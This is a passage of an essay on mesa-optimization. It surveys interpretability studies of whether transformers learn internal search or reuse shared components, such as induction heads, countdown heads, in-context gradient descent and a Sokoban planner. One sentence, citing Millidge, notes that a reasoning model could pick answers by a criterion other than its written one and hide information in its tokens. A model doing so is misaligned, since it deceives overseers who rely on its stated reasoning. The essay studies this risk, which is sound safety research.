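The limit of one pass matters much less for a model that writes out its reasoning, since every new token brings another pass. A 50-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering can perform up to 500,000 layer steps in sequence. It can propose a solution, check it, and try another if it finds a mistake, using the text to keep track of what it has rejected. According to Musat, several researchers have proved that a transformer that writes intermediate tokens can compute anything a computer can, given enough text, even with fixed-precision weights.

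Hubinger and colleagues predicted that a model able to save and recall intermediate results would be more likely to become a mesa-optimizer, because it would have more time to finish its computations. Millidge distinguished between a mesa-optimizer inside one pass and one that forms across several linked passes. He described step-by-step reasoning as a very basic kind of direct optimization.

I think written search meets the 2019 definition if we count the text as part of the system, as we would count a person's scratch paper. The model compares candidates and represents a criterion for ranking them. But this differs somewhat from the search that the compression argument predicted, which training would favor for its short description. Developers of reasoning models reward correct answers and let the model write at length, so training could favor trying and checking because it works. The criterion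 may also come from the prompt, where a user can change it with a sentence. A model could still choose by a different criterion from the one it writes down, and Millidge pointed out that it could hide information in its tokens for later passes to use.

When a model writes out its steps, its weights need only one procedure for proposing, checking and backtracking, which it can apply to a thousand candidates without storing a thousand copies. That procedure can also use every component in the library, so this regime favors a library with a search subroutine. Searching this way saves weights but takes more running time, and each token costs money. Answering familiar tasks directly still takes fewer tokens, so I expect a model under pressure to be brief to search only when its specialists are unreliable.

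### Transformers trained to search

*Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether transformers can run a search one step at a time. The model explores a tree that it can't see in full. At each step, it picks a node it has not visited, and the environment reveals the node's children and a noisy estimate of its value. The model must balance promising branches against unexplored ones.

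They first proved that suitable weights exist. A three-layer transformer can exactly carry out the greedy strategy of visiting a child of the node with the highest estimated value. The first layer marks which nodes the model has visited and which the environment has only listed. The second finds the unvisited nodes and looks up their parents' values, and the third picks the node whose parent has the highest value. Twelve layers are enough for more complicated strategies, including UCT, a standard rule for balancing exploration against exploitation in tree search. The number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the search, because the search history is in the text. The proof uses an idealized transformer and doesn't show that training would find these weights.

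Kim and colleagues then recorded 20,000 runs of the search algorithms and trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on 70 percent of them, keeping the rest for validation. One task used trees with 64 endpoints, eight of them with rewards, and gave the model 50 steps. The other used small mazes. The trained models scored about as well as the algorithms they imitated. Their step-by-step choices also closely matched those of the simpler strategies, which choose directly among unvisited nodes. The choices differed much more for strategies that work down from the top of the tree, such as UCT. The researchers attributed this partly to randomness in the algorithms and partly to training records that left out the path through the tree. A network can therefore match a search algorithm's results without reproducing its decisions, so good performance alone doesn't show which procedure it learned.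 The models also handled somewhat longer searches and other changes to the task, but their performance fell as the problems moved further from the training data.

Existing language models did poorly on the same kind of tree. Qwen3-8B, a small model released in 2025, did about as well as picking unvisited nodes at random, and its reasoning version did worse. Being able to write a long chain of thought evidently doesn't guarantee good search, at least in a model of that size.

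Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on search records from a more realistic task, in which the model moves from one academic paper to others until it reaches a target. A stronger language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced the records in combination with UCT. Fine-tuning raised the share of runs that reached the target from 26.2 to 50.0 percent. Adding an external UCT algorithm raised the original model's success only to 28.6 percent and the fine-tuned model's to 54.8 percent. The reported uncertainty on each figure is about 7 or 8 percentage points, so the gains from the external algorithm could be noise, but the gain from fine-tuning is less likely to be. Some of that gain may have come from better judgment about papers, since the model also proposed and evaluated the steps itself.

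All of these models learned from demonstrations of search, so the experiments show that transformers can learn to search from examples, but not that they will invent a search algorithm because it is compact. Kim and colleagues also acknowledged that calling an external search algorithm may be more practical than teaching the model to search.

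## Which components language models reuse across tasks

Bit counts and models trained on demonstrations of search do not show what ordinary training puts inside a language model. Researchers have mostly studied that question one task at a time, by looking for the task's circuit, the subset of a model's components that produces its behavior on that task. A few have also compared the circuits of different tasks. The components are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, groups of neurons that process each token's list of numbers separately.

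### Tracing a circuit

The simplest way to test a component is to ablate it, replacing its output with zero or its average, and measure how much worse the model performs. A drop in performance shows that the model depends on the component, but not what the component contributes or which later components use it.

Patching gives a more detailed answer by comparing two nearly identical inputs. After "Mary and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", the next word should be "Mary". If the second sentence begins with "Mary" instead, the next word should be "Tom". A researcher can run the model on the altered text but replace one attention head's output with its output on the original text. If this makes "Mary" more likely, the head's output helps to determine the name. This test can't show whether the head affects the answer directly or through other heads.

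Path patching isolates one route at a time, using four runs:

1. Run the model on the original text and record every component's output.
2. Do the same with the altered text.
3. Run the altered text again, but give one head (the sender) its output from the original. Hold the later components at their values from step 2, except for one (the receiver), which computes a new output from what it now gets.
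4. Run the altered text once more with the receiver's new output in place, and measure how far the model's preference has moved toward "Mary".

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared tasks by finding the attention heads that affect the answer directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on backwards through the network. They let the MLP blocks recompute in every run, so they isolated only the routes between attention heads.

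### Induction heads and function vector heads

Induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, were the first well-supported example of a component that helps with many tasks. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's error was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Most of this ability appeared abruptly, when induction heads formed. Architecture changes that shifted when the heads could form also shifted when the ability improved. In small models, ablating the heads removed much of the ability.

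"In-context learning" can also mean, more narrowly, learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. For example, a prompt might list ten countries with their capitals and then name an eleventh country. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this ability in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found that it depends mainly on a different kind of head.

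They called these function vector heads, after earlier work showing that some heads' outputs encode which task the examples demonstrate. To find them, the researchers averaged a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in new prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the average output. The head scored highly if this helped the model recover the correct answer.

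In seven of the 12 models, the top 2 percent of induction heads and the top 2 percent of function vector heads did not overlap. In the others, the overlap was between 5 and 15 percent. But heads of each kind also scored fairly high on the measure used to identify the other, which may have misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but spared the top function vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters did about as well on few-shot tasks as after losing random heads. Ablating function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still seriously hurt performance. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

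The 2022 measure gave the opposite result, with induction heads mattering more in models with over 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models grew. This makes sense if much of the benefit of a long text comes from repeated names and phrases. The later work therefore limits the claim about induction heads. They are reusable parts that help predict text, but they probably aren't the main way larger models pick up a task from examples.

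Some function vector heads began as induction heads and changed later in training, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. If so, a shared component can help the model learn another shared component, as well as being a part that specialists use.

Neither induction heads nor function vector heads compare candidates against a goal. A function vector head looks more relevant than an induction head because adding its output to the model's computation can make the model perform a task without any examples. This resembles the retargeting that Wentworth hoped to do with a search module, since one representation determines what the network does next. But the representation indicates which mapping to apply, such as country to capital, and the model can apply it without trying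 several answers. In the bit count, the representation is closer to a router's output than to a search goal.

Small shared components also appear reliably in separately trained networks. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) examined four sizes of Pythia model, with nine training runs per size, each from different random starting weights. He looked for heads that attend to the preceding token, as the helper of an induction head does. In models of every size, these heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. Their positions in the network varied much more than their timing. Trott measured only where the heads attend, which doesn't prove what the models use them for. Still, the consistent timing fits the idea in Michaud and colleagues' quantization model that networks learn the most widely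 useful skills first.

### Two tasks that share most of their heads

A model could reuse a part as simple as an induction head while handling everything else separately, so Merullo and colleagues asked whether GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) reuses larger structures.

Their starting point was a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2 Small for problems like the one about Mary and Tom. They confirmed that GPT-2 Medium has essentially the same circuit:

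1. Induction heads and similar heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice.
2. Inhibition heads use this to reduce the attention that later heads pay to "Tom".
3. Mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its probability as the next word. A "negative mover" head also lowers the probability of "Tom".

In the second task, the prompt might describe a red cup, a black pen and a yellow ball, then ask for the color of the cup. The model again detects a repeated word, this time "cup". "Content gatherer" heads, rather than inhibition heads, then collect information about which object the question concerns, and mover heads copy one of the colors. When the researchers blocked the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35 percent, about the same as guessing among the three colors at random.

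Merullo and colleagues kept the most important 2 percent of heads for each task. This gave 32 distinct heads across the two tasks, 25 of which were common to both. The other seven were three inhibition heads, the negative mover and three content gatherers.

GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6 percent of the color questions correctly. It always named one of the three colors, which suggested that it was failing to rule out the wrong ones. Its three inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colors. When the researchers made these heads and the negative mover head attend only to the two wrong colors, accuracy rose to 93.7 percent, and no correct answer became wrong. Accuracy was 81.5 percent when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1 percent when they changed only the negative mover head.

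The 93.7 percent doesn't measure what GPT-2 Medium could do unaided, because the researchers needed to know the answer to choose the wrong colors. Further along the circuit, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colors and contributed about three times as much to the correct answer, as expected from the circuit for names. This is much better evidence of reuse than a count of shared heads, because a signal inserted at one point had the same effect on later heads in a different task.

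The two tasks were a favorable choice, however, because the researchers already knew the color task and had noticed that it called for a similar strategy. Other tasks overlapped much less. One required a plausible end date, as in "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits must be greater than 32. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit for this task shares essentially no heads or behaviors with the circuit for names. In GPT-2 Medium, it has 18 components, of which three also belong to the circuit for names and four to the circuit for colors. MLP blocks do most of the numerical comparison. The circuit for recalling a country's capital included four of the shared mover heads, but only a quarter of the whole circuit overlapped.

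The overlap between names and colors also shrank in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But in GPT-2 XL, some of the top heads for names played the same role on the color task, though other heads had larger effects there. This preliminary analysis suggests a problem for the compression argument, because a model with many interchangeable copying heads has stored the copying operation more than once. Larger models have more room, and at least here they seem to use some of it for redundancy.

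This circuit comes fairly close to comparing candidates against a goal, because it selects one of several names or colors, and in the color task the question determines which one is right. But the candidates are words already in the prompt, and the circuit picks the one that matches the question or the one that no head has inhibited. It does not compute the consequences of choosing each color. By the 2019 paper's definition, this is at most a very small search over a list supplied by the prompt, and an ordinary lookup describes it just as well.

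### Counting down to a target length

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, studied a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They first asked it for sentences of a given length that end in a given word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". The model almost always gets the length exactly right up to ten words. At 24 words, its median error is less than four words.

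To find where the model keeps the target length, the researchers used two prompts that differed only in the number of words requested, such as twelve and eight. While the model wrote the longer sentence, they inserted activations (a component's or layer's numerical outputs) from the shorter prompt at the token "-word", which follows the number. They then checked whether the model was ready to write "telescope" as the eighth word. Insertions between about layer 4 and layer 18 had a large effect. After layer 18 the effect nearly vanished, so the length information must have reached later tokens by then.

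Three attention heads in layer 18 read strongly from that token. One is most active early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third at the end. Their combined output grows smoothly and peaks just before the target length.

An attention head computes a "query" at the current token and a "key" at each earlier token, and reads most from the token whose key best matches the query. In these heads, the key at "-word" encodes the target length, and the query encodes the current position. The match improves as the position approaches the target. For two of the heads, it is closest when the position and target are about equal, while the third responds earlier.

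In another experiment, the prompt didn't mention a length. The model was given two random strings of equal length, either 30, 40 or 50 characters, and was about to finish a third. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the ends of the first two strings with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then usually predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length, nearly as accurately as if it had been given the shorter strings.

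The researchers also found that the model represents stated and inferred lengths in similar ways. When they matched each length in one kind of prompt to the length with the most similar activation in another kind, the relationship was close to a straight line (*r*² between 0.93 and 0.97). A shared scale would produce this pattern, with a fixed conversion rate between words and characters.

To look for other uses, they built probes from the output of layer 18's attention heads near the end of a sentence and ran them on 10,000 samples of general text and 5,000 chat conversations. The probes responded strongly near the ends of DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes, table cells and tweets quoted in news articles. The probes also responded strongly to haikus, sequences of coin tosses and rounded numbers. With a tweet, the model has to infer what kind of text it is reading before it can predict that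 the text will end soon.

The evidence for these other uses is weaker than for requested sentences and repeated strings, the only cases in which the researchers intervened on the length information. A language model labeled the strong responses, and the researchers selected the ones they found interesting. Examples chosen this way can't show how often a probe also responds when nothing is about to end. Even so, it would be odd for so many unrelated kinds of text to produce the same signal if the heads served only sentence planning.

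They also found the same geometric arrangement of lengths and positions that Gurnee and coauthors reported in 2025 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku when it breaks lines in fixed-width text. Trott distinguishes whether components in two models share a function, geometry, position, training history or connections to other parts. The evidence for the countdown covers function and geometry, which is enough to suggest that two separately trained models learned a similar solution.

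Of the reused components found so far, the countdown heads are the strongest candidates for representing a goal. They accept many different targets, and changing the target changes the behavior in the expected way. But they compare one position with one target, much like the thermostat that Vendrov's definition of search excluded. They don't propose several sentences and pick the one with the right length.

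The full task might involve more than counting, since a good ten-word sentence has to lead up to "telescope". The model could choose its earlier words by comparing several continuations, or it could have learned which words usually lead up to a noun like that. The countdown experiments examined only how the model tracks length, so they don't show how it chooses the earlier words.

### Six circuits and seventeen common components

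Both studies found a part by analyzing one task and then looked for it elsewhere. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, instead compared six tasks in each of five models with up to 4 billion parameters: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the problem with two names, a multiple-choice question about colors, and two sets of school science questions.

Path patching would have been too slow for 1,000 examples of every task, so they used two faster methods that estimate the effect of patching from gradients. They kept the top 10 percent of components for each example and defined a task's circuit as the components kept in at least half of its examples.

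In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for the six tasks had between 55 and 62 components each, and 17 components appeared in all six. Three of the 17 were attention heads and 14 were MLP blocks, half of the model's 28 MLP blocks.

Li and Subramani then removed each task's circuit and compared the damage with the average damage from removing the other tasks' circuits. They did the same for circuits made of individual neurons from the MLP blocks. Each cell gives the results of the two estimation methods:

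| | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 / 5.4 points | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

The model uses nearly the same heads and blocks for every example of a task, but it also uses many of them for other tasks. Removing the circuit for science questions therefore hurts performance on logic problems about as much as removing the circuit for logic. At the level of neurons, the circuits differ between tasks, but also between examples of the same task.

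The gap between the two columns is the main reason to be careful with overlap figures. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons. If addition uses 400 neurons in a block and naming a color uses a different 400, the block counts as shared even though the tasks share none of its neurons. Models can also represent more features than they have neurons, by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across many neurons. So even a neuron that two tasks share may not do the same job in both. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis on one model with features that another method had extracted from it, and the results were similar to those for neurons.

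The measured overlap between two tasks' circuits can also depend on the threshold for including a component. Overlap here is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either, the same measure that gives 25/32, or 0.78, for names and colors. With one estimation method, the average overlap was about 0.38 when a component had to appear in half of the examples, and nearly zero when it had to appear in all of them. With the other method, the overlap hardly changed with the threshold in most models.

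The two methods also disagreed about which components matter. For the same task in the same model, the overlap between their circuits averaged 0.23, less than the 0.56 average between circuits for two different tasks that were both found with the more generous method. A figure such as "78 percent shared" means little without the method, the threshold and the size of the units.

Li and Subramani point out that two tasks might share a component because they use the same algorithm or because every task needs that component, a distinction that earlier work on overlap had missed. For example, an early MLP block may turn tokens into a form that all later layers need. Removing it would hurt every task, even if the tasks had nothing else in common.

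What little is known about the 17 common components points in this direction. One of the three attention heads sends about 76 percent of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which usually means the head contributes little. Another sends about 74 percent to the body of the prompt, especially to the relevant parts, such as the digits in an addition problem or the names in a sentence. The third divides its attention between the two. The three heads seem to gather information in general ways, and none appears to rank candidates. The 14 MLP blocks plausibly store facts and prepare representations for later layers, but nobody has analyzed what they do, so the study can't rule out that they include something more elaborate.

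### Arithmetic as an exception

When Li and Subramani compared pairs of circuits under the strictest threshold, removing the components that two tasks shared usually reduced accuracy the most. But removing the components used for addition and not for the other task reduced accuracy on addition by 95 percent, while the same kind of removal reduced accuracy on the other five tasks by an average of 25 percent. Llama and the other models therefore seem to have components fairly specialized for arithmetic.

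Addition components can also serve problems written without a plus sign. Dunefsky and colleagues cite 2026 work by Feucht and coauthors, who found a base-10 addition subcircuit that Llama uses for months, weekdays and hours as well as plain numbers. For example, Llama could find the month eight months after August by computing 8 + 8 = 16 and then converting month 16 to April. A model that calculated this way would need one addition routine and a small conversion for each kind of cycle.

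These findings are consistent if addition is a component shared by a narrow family of tasks, those that involve quantities. It looks specialized next to a problem about who received a ball, where it is of little use. The 2026 comparison couldn't have revealed this reuse because its six tasks included only one kind of arithmetic. A library organized this way would have a few components that nearly every task needs and many more that serve particular families of tasks.

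An addition routine doesn't need to compare candidate answers, because it computes the sum directly from two quantities. The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 does compare numbers, since it favors end years later than the start year. But it applies a fixed heuristic about dates that raises the probability of a whole range of acceptable answers, and it doesn't rank answers by how well they achieve an objective of the model.

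### What reuse implies for the compression argument

The induction heads, mover heads and countdown heads are evidence, at least for language, against the assumption in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model that every instance requires a completely distinct policy. The amount of common structure in the extended version of the model is clearly greater than zero, which weakens the claim that diversity alone pushes training toward search.

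There is weaker evidence that models reuse parts because training favors short programs. Parts can become common because they are useful early and often, as in the quantization model. Pressure toward short programs would also discourage duplicates, and the heads in GPT-2 XL suggest that larger models still have them. Another result from Li and Subramani doesn't fit the idea that training steadily compresses the machinery for each task. In OLMo-2-1B, the components that recurred in nearly every example of a task made up 44 to 67 percent of an example's circuit early in training, and a much smaller share later. This measures consistency within a task in one small model, so it doesn't show that sharing between tasks declined.

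Reuse also doesn't show whether a model is a library without search, a library with a search subroutine or a network driven by one search, because all three could contain the parts described here. Finding no comparison of candidates in these parts is only weak evidence that models don't search, because most of the tasks don't require search. Copying a name, naming a color or ending a string at the right place requires little more than finding the relevant information. Li and Subramani included no tasks that require several steps or a long answer.

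The function vector and countdown results change what a good test for search would look like. Replacing a goal representation, the test that Wentworth's view suggests, is not enough, because Llama switches to a new target length without any apparent search. A search should also respond when its estimate of a rejected option changes. Suppose a model plans a route, and a researcher patches its internal estimate of a rejected route's length so that the route looks shortest. If the model switches to that route, it was comparing estimates. If the heads that compare these estimates also do so when the model chooses a chess move or schedules a meeting, they would be a shared search. None of the reuse studies has found one yet.

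## When training replaces many stored solutions with one procedure

Nobody knows how many tasks a large language model is trained on, or how much those tasks have in common. With small networks and artificial tasks, researchers can control both. They can train the same network on 64 tasks or on 32,000. Because they design the tasks, they can also calculate how a network would answer if it had stored every task, and how it would answer if it used one procedure for all of them.

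### Regression with a limited set of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers to predict numbers. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. Each example consisted of eight random inputs and an answer, which was the weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. A sequence held up to 16 examples from one task, and the transformer had to predict each answer from the examples before it. The researchers fixed the set of tasks in advance and varied its size up to about a million.

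A network that has stored the tasks does best by checking how well each one explains the examples so far and averaging their predictions, with more weight on the better fits. A network that must handle any possible task does best with ridge regression, a form of least squares that allows for noise:

$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

*X* holds the inputs seen so far, *y* holds their answers, σ² is the noise variance, *I* is the identity matrix and *ŵ* is the estimate of the hidden weights. The formula contains no stored tasks.

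Suppose there is one input instead of eight, and the two stored tasks have weights 1 and 3. Five examples arrive, each with input 1 and answer 2.2. At the noise level in the experiment (a variance of 0.25), these answers are about 3,000 times more likely under a weight of 3 than under a weight of 1, so the stored-task method settles on 3. Ridge regression divides 11 (the sum of the products) by 5.25 (the sum of the squared inputs plus the noise variance) and gets about 2.1. If the true weight is 2.2, ridge regression is nearly right, and the stored-task method will stay wrong however many examples it is given. On the training tasks, though, the stored-task method is more accurate than ridge regression, and it has the lowest training loss any network could reach.

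When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformers matched the stored-task method and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, their predictions moved toward ridge regression. With just over 32,000, they did as well as ridge regression on new tasks.

The effect of training on more sequences per task shows a sharper switch. The extra data made the network less like ridge regression with 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, but more like it from 32,768 tasks upward, even though the stored-task method would have given a lower training loss. A smaller transformer switched between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it four times longer didn't move the threshold.

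A network might look general only because it stores its tasks imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues therefore compared the transformers with a less precise version of the stored-task method, tuned to do as well as possible on new tasks. The transformers still did better.

Lack of space alone probably doesn't explain the switch. Storing 32,768 tasks takes about 262,000 numbers, and a transformer of the size used has roughly 1.6 million weights. However, the network also has to retrieve the tasks it stores.

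Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, although the networks also performed worse. This somewhat supports the idea that penalizing large weights favors general procedures, though the experiments on tiny recurrent networks gave reason to doubt it. Making the smaller transformer wider or deeper raised the threshold, so the larger versions stored more tasks before switching to one procedure.

The stored-task method scores a list of candidates by how well they fit, so it is closer to the 2019 definition of search than ridge regression is. Ridge regression, which the networks' outputs matched better after training on more tasks, computes its answer directly and needs no candidates, as in the least-squares example that Sourbut used against Wentworth's definition. The change is therefore not a switch from memorizing to searching. Raventós and colleagues compared only the networks' outputs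 with the two methods, so their results don't show whether a network trained on few tasks really scores a list internally.

### A trade between loss and length

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offered an explanation close to the compression argument. They studied transformers on regression, classification, and predicting the next ball drawn from an urn after seeing earlier draws. In all three tasks, the transformers behaved like a mixture of a stored-task predictor and a general one, and the balance shifted with the number of tasks and the length of training.

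They modeled the balance as follows:

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) \;-\; \log 2\,\left(K_M(D)^{\beta} - K_G(D)^{\beta}\right)$$

*D* is the number of tasks and *N* the amount of training. When η is positive, the stored-task predictor dominates, and when it is negative, the general one does. Δ*L* is how much lower the stored-task predictor's loss is than the general predictor's on the training tasks. *K<sub>M</sub>* and *K<sub>G</sub>* are the description lengths of the stored-task and general predictors. The researchers estimated these lengths by running standard compression programs on the code and data each predictor needs. They fitted only α, β and γ to the transformers' behavior.

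Early in training, *N* is small and the length term matters most, so the network uses the shorter, general predictor. With more training, the stored-task predictor's advantage in loss adds up, and the network switches to it. More tasks delay this switch because a longer list takes more bits to store. If α were 0.5 and the gap in length between the two predictors doubled, the switch would happen at four times the *N*. More tasks also shrink the advantage in loss, because a long enough list covers nearly everything that could come up. If the advantage nearly vanishes, the network may never switch.

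With three fitted numbers per setting, the model predicted the transformers' outputs closely, with an average *R*² of 0.97 for regression across many combinations of network width, sequence length and task size. This is the best evidence so far that description length, or something that tracks it, affects which solution training finds. The evidence is indirect because the researchers assumed a preference for short programs and then showed that the assumption fits. They also describe the link between a program's compressed size and its cost inside a transformer as a crucial limitation, and their settings had only two serious candidate solutions.

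Two of their findings fit poorly with the compression argument. First, in the middle range of task counts, a network that learns the general procedure during training later goes back to stored solutions, much as Wentworth's general search might come to look up familiar plans. Second, the penalty on length fell exponentially as networks got wider. If that held for much larger models, there would be less pressure on them to replace stored solutions with a single procedure.

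Wurgaft and colleagues also disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens when there are many tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that networks above the threshold only ever moved closer to the general method, but in the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues' transformers kept drifting slowly toward stored solutions.

### Two thresholds instead of one

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) offer a possible reconciliation in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They had a two-layer transformer predict the next symbol in random sequences generated by a fixed set of Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. Each chain had ten possible symbols and its own table of probabilities.

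| Number of chains in training | What the transformer did |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Stored the chains and never learned to handle new ones |
| About 94 to about 7,000 | Learned a general method, then went back to stored chains |
| More than about 7,000 | Kept the general method, by extrapolation |

The general method is an induction head that counts. In the sequence "A B A C A B A", the symbol A has been followed by B twice and C once, so the head predicts B with probability two thirds and C with probability one third. It averages what came after every earlier A instead of copying the symbol that followed one of them. The method works for any chain because it uses only the sequence in front of it. Training on more tasks therefore produced a general procedure, but that procedure was an induction head, the best-known shared component, rather than a search.

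The circuit for stored chains instead turns each pair of neighboring symbols into a list of numbers, averages those lists over the whole sequence, and uses the average to look up the right table. Gibson and colleagues call this average a task vector. When they replaced one chain's task vector with another's, the transformer predicted according to the other chain. So changing a single representation redirects the memorizing network's behavior, as with function vectors in language models, and the network identifies a chain without comparing the stored chains one at a time.

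The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first. The general circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while storing takes longer with more chains. To test this, Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general circuit, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they made storing much easier by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose about tenfold. Slowing the general circuit did not change the network's architecture, so comparing description lengths could not have predicted the resulting shift.

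The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. In a simplified model of the storing circuit, the part that turns a task vector into probabilities mostly set the limit, and removing one layer from that part cut the number of chains it could handle by a factor of ten. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, since a network above the threshold might still switch back after enough training. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains each network had memorized, gave about 5,000. A slow drift toward stored solutions, like the one Wurgaft and colleagues saw, would be normal below this threshold, and the stable generalization that Raventós and colleagues reported would be normal above it. The tasks differ, though, so one threshold can't be converted directly into the other.

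### Gradient descent inside the network

Some researchers describe the general procedure as an optimizer. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues claim that ordinary training on next-token prediction puts a gradient-based learning algorithm inside the model. They take the term "mesa-optimization" from *Risks from Learned Optimization*. An earlier paper from the same line of work, *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), made a similar claim about networks trained explicitly on regression tasks.

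In the 2023 experiments, each sequence came from a simple dynamical system, such as one that multiplies its current state by a fixed matrix to get the next. Every sequence has its own matrix, so the network has to estimate it from the sequence. The error it would minimize is

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

Here *s<sub>t′</sub>* is the observation at time *t′*, and Φ is the current guess at the matrix. The sum measures how badly Φ would have predicted the sequence so far.

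With single numbers, the matrix is just a multiplier. Take the sequence 1, 2, 4, whose next term is 8. Start with a multiplier of 0 and take steps of size 0.1 in the direction that reduces the error:

1. The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) give a correction of 0.1 × (1×2 + 2×4) = 1, so the multiplier becomes 1 and the prediction is 4.
2. The remaining errors are 1 and 2. The correction is 0.1 × (1×1 + 2×2) = 0.5, so the multiplier becomes 1.5 and the prediction is 6.
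3. The next correction is 0.25, and the prediction rises to 7.

An attention head can do one such step without explicitly representing the multiplier. To get the prediction of 4 in step 1, it compares the current observation, 4, with each earlier one by multiplying them, which gives 4×1 and 4×2. It then uses these products to weight the observations that followed: 0.1 × (4×2 + 8×4) = 4. This is a softer version of what an induction head does. An induction head picks out the closest match, while this head counts every earlier observation in proportion to its similarity to the current one.

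Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a simplified attention layer can take such a step exactly. When they trained a single layer, its weights and predictions matched this solution almost perfectly. In deeper simplified networks, a formula with 16 parameters per attention head reproduced what training had put into 3,200. In standard transformers with three and seven layers, the error fell with sequence length almost exactly as it would after three and seven steps, respectively, of an improved version of the algorithm. One such procedure is enough for a hundred different systems, so this is a good small example of compression producing a single general procedure.

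Others dispute which algorithm it is. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* that for one simplified attention layer, the best possible weights carry out one step of gradient descent, adjusted to the shape of the data. For deeper networks, they proved only that some of the weights at which training could stop work this way. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a second-order method, which takes account of both the slope and how it changes. In the example above, such a method would divide 10 (the sum of the products) by 5 (the sum of the squared inputs) and reach the correct multiplier, 2, in one step. This dispute matters less for the compression argument than it seems to, because each candidate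 is a short algorithm that fits a model to the context.

A bigger problem is that the sequences are synthetic and mostly come from simple equations, and von Oswald and colleagues limit their explanation to the settings they considered. In language models, function vector heads seem to matter more than induction heads for learning a task from examples. Function vector heads appear to select a mapping the model already has, rather than fit a new model to the context by gradient descent.

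Even if language models did run gradient descent internally, it would only partly match the kind of search the compression argument is about. It is a learned procedure that improves a guess by a fixed standard, and Hubinger and colleagues would call gradient descent an optimizer when engineers run it. But its objective is always to predict the sequence, and only the fitted multiplier changes from one sequence to another. The network doesn't rank actions or plans, and the objective doesn't reward influencing anything outside the text. The clearest general procedure with its own objective is therefore a learning rule, which handles many tasks compactly but gives little support to the worry about a model that pursues a goal.

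### A planner in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a closer match, because the network has to choose actions. The player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed the internals of a network that had learned the game by trial and error. Its training covered two billion moves on 900,000 levels and included no planning algorithm.

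The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for each square of the level. In some channels, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will be pushed in a particular direction, such as down. Taufeeque and colleagues call these path channels, and the pattern of high numbers in them is the plan. The network builds it in four steps, which overlap in time:

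1. Small weight patterns, called kernels, detect the boxes, the targets and the player, and start short path segments next to them.
2. Other kernels extend the segments one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, either straight ahead or around a corner.
3. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another route can grow.
4. When two directions compete on the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

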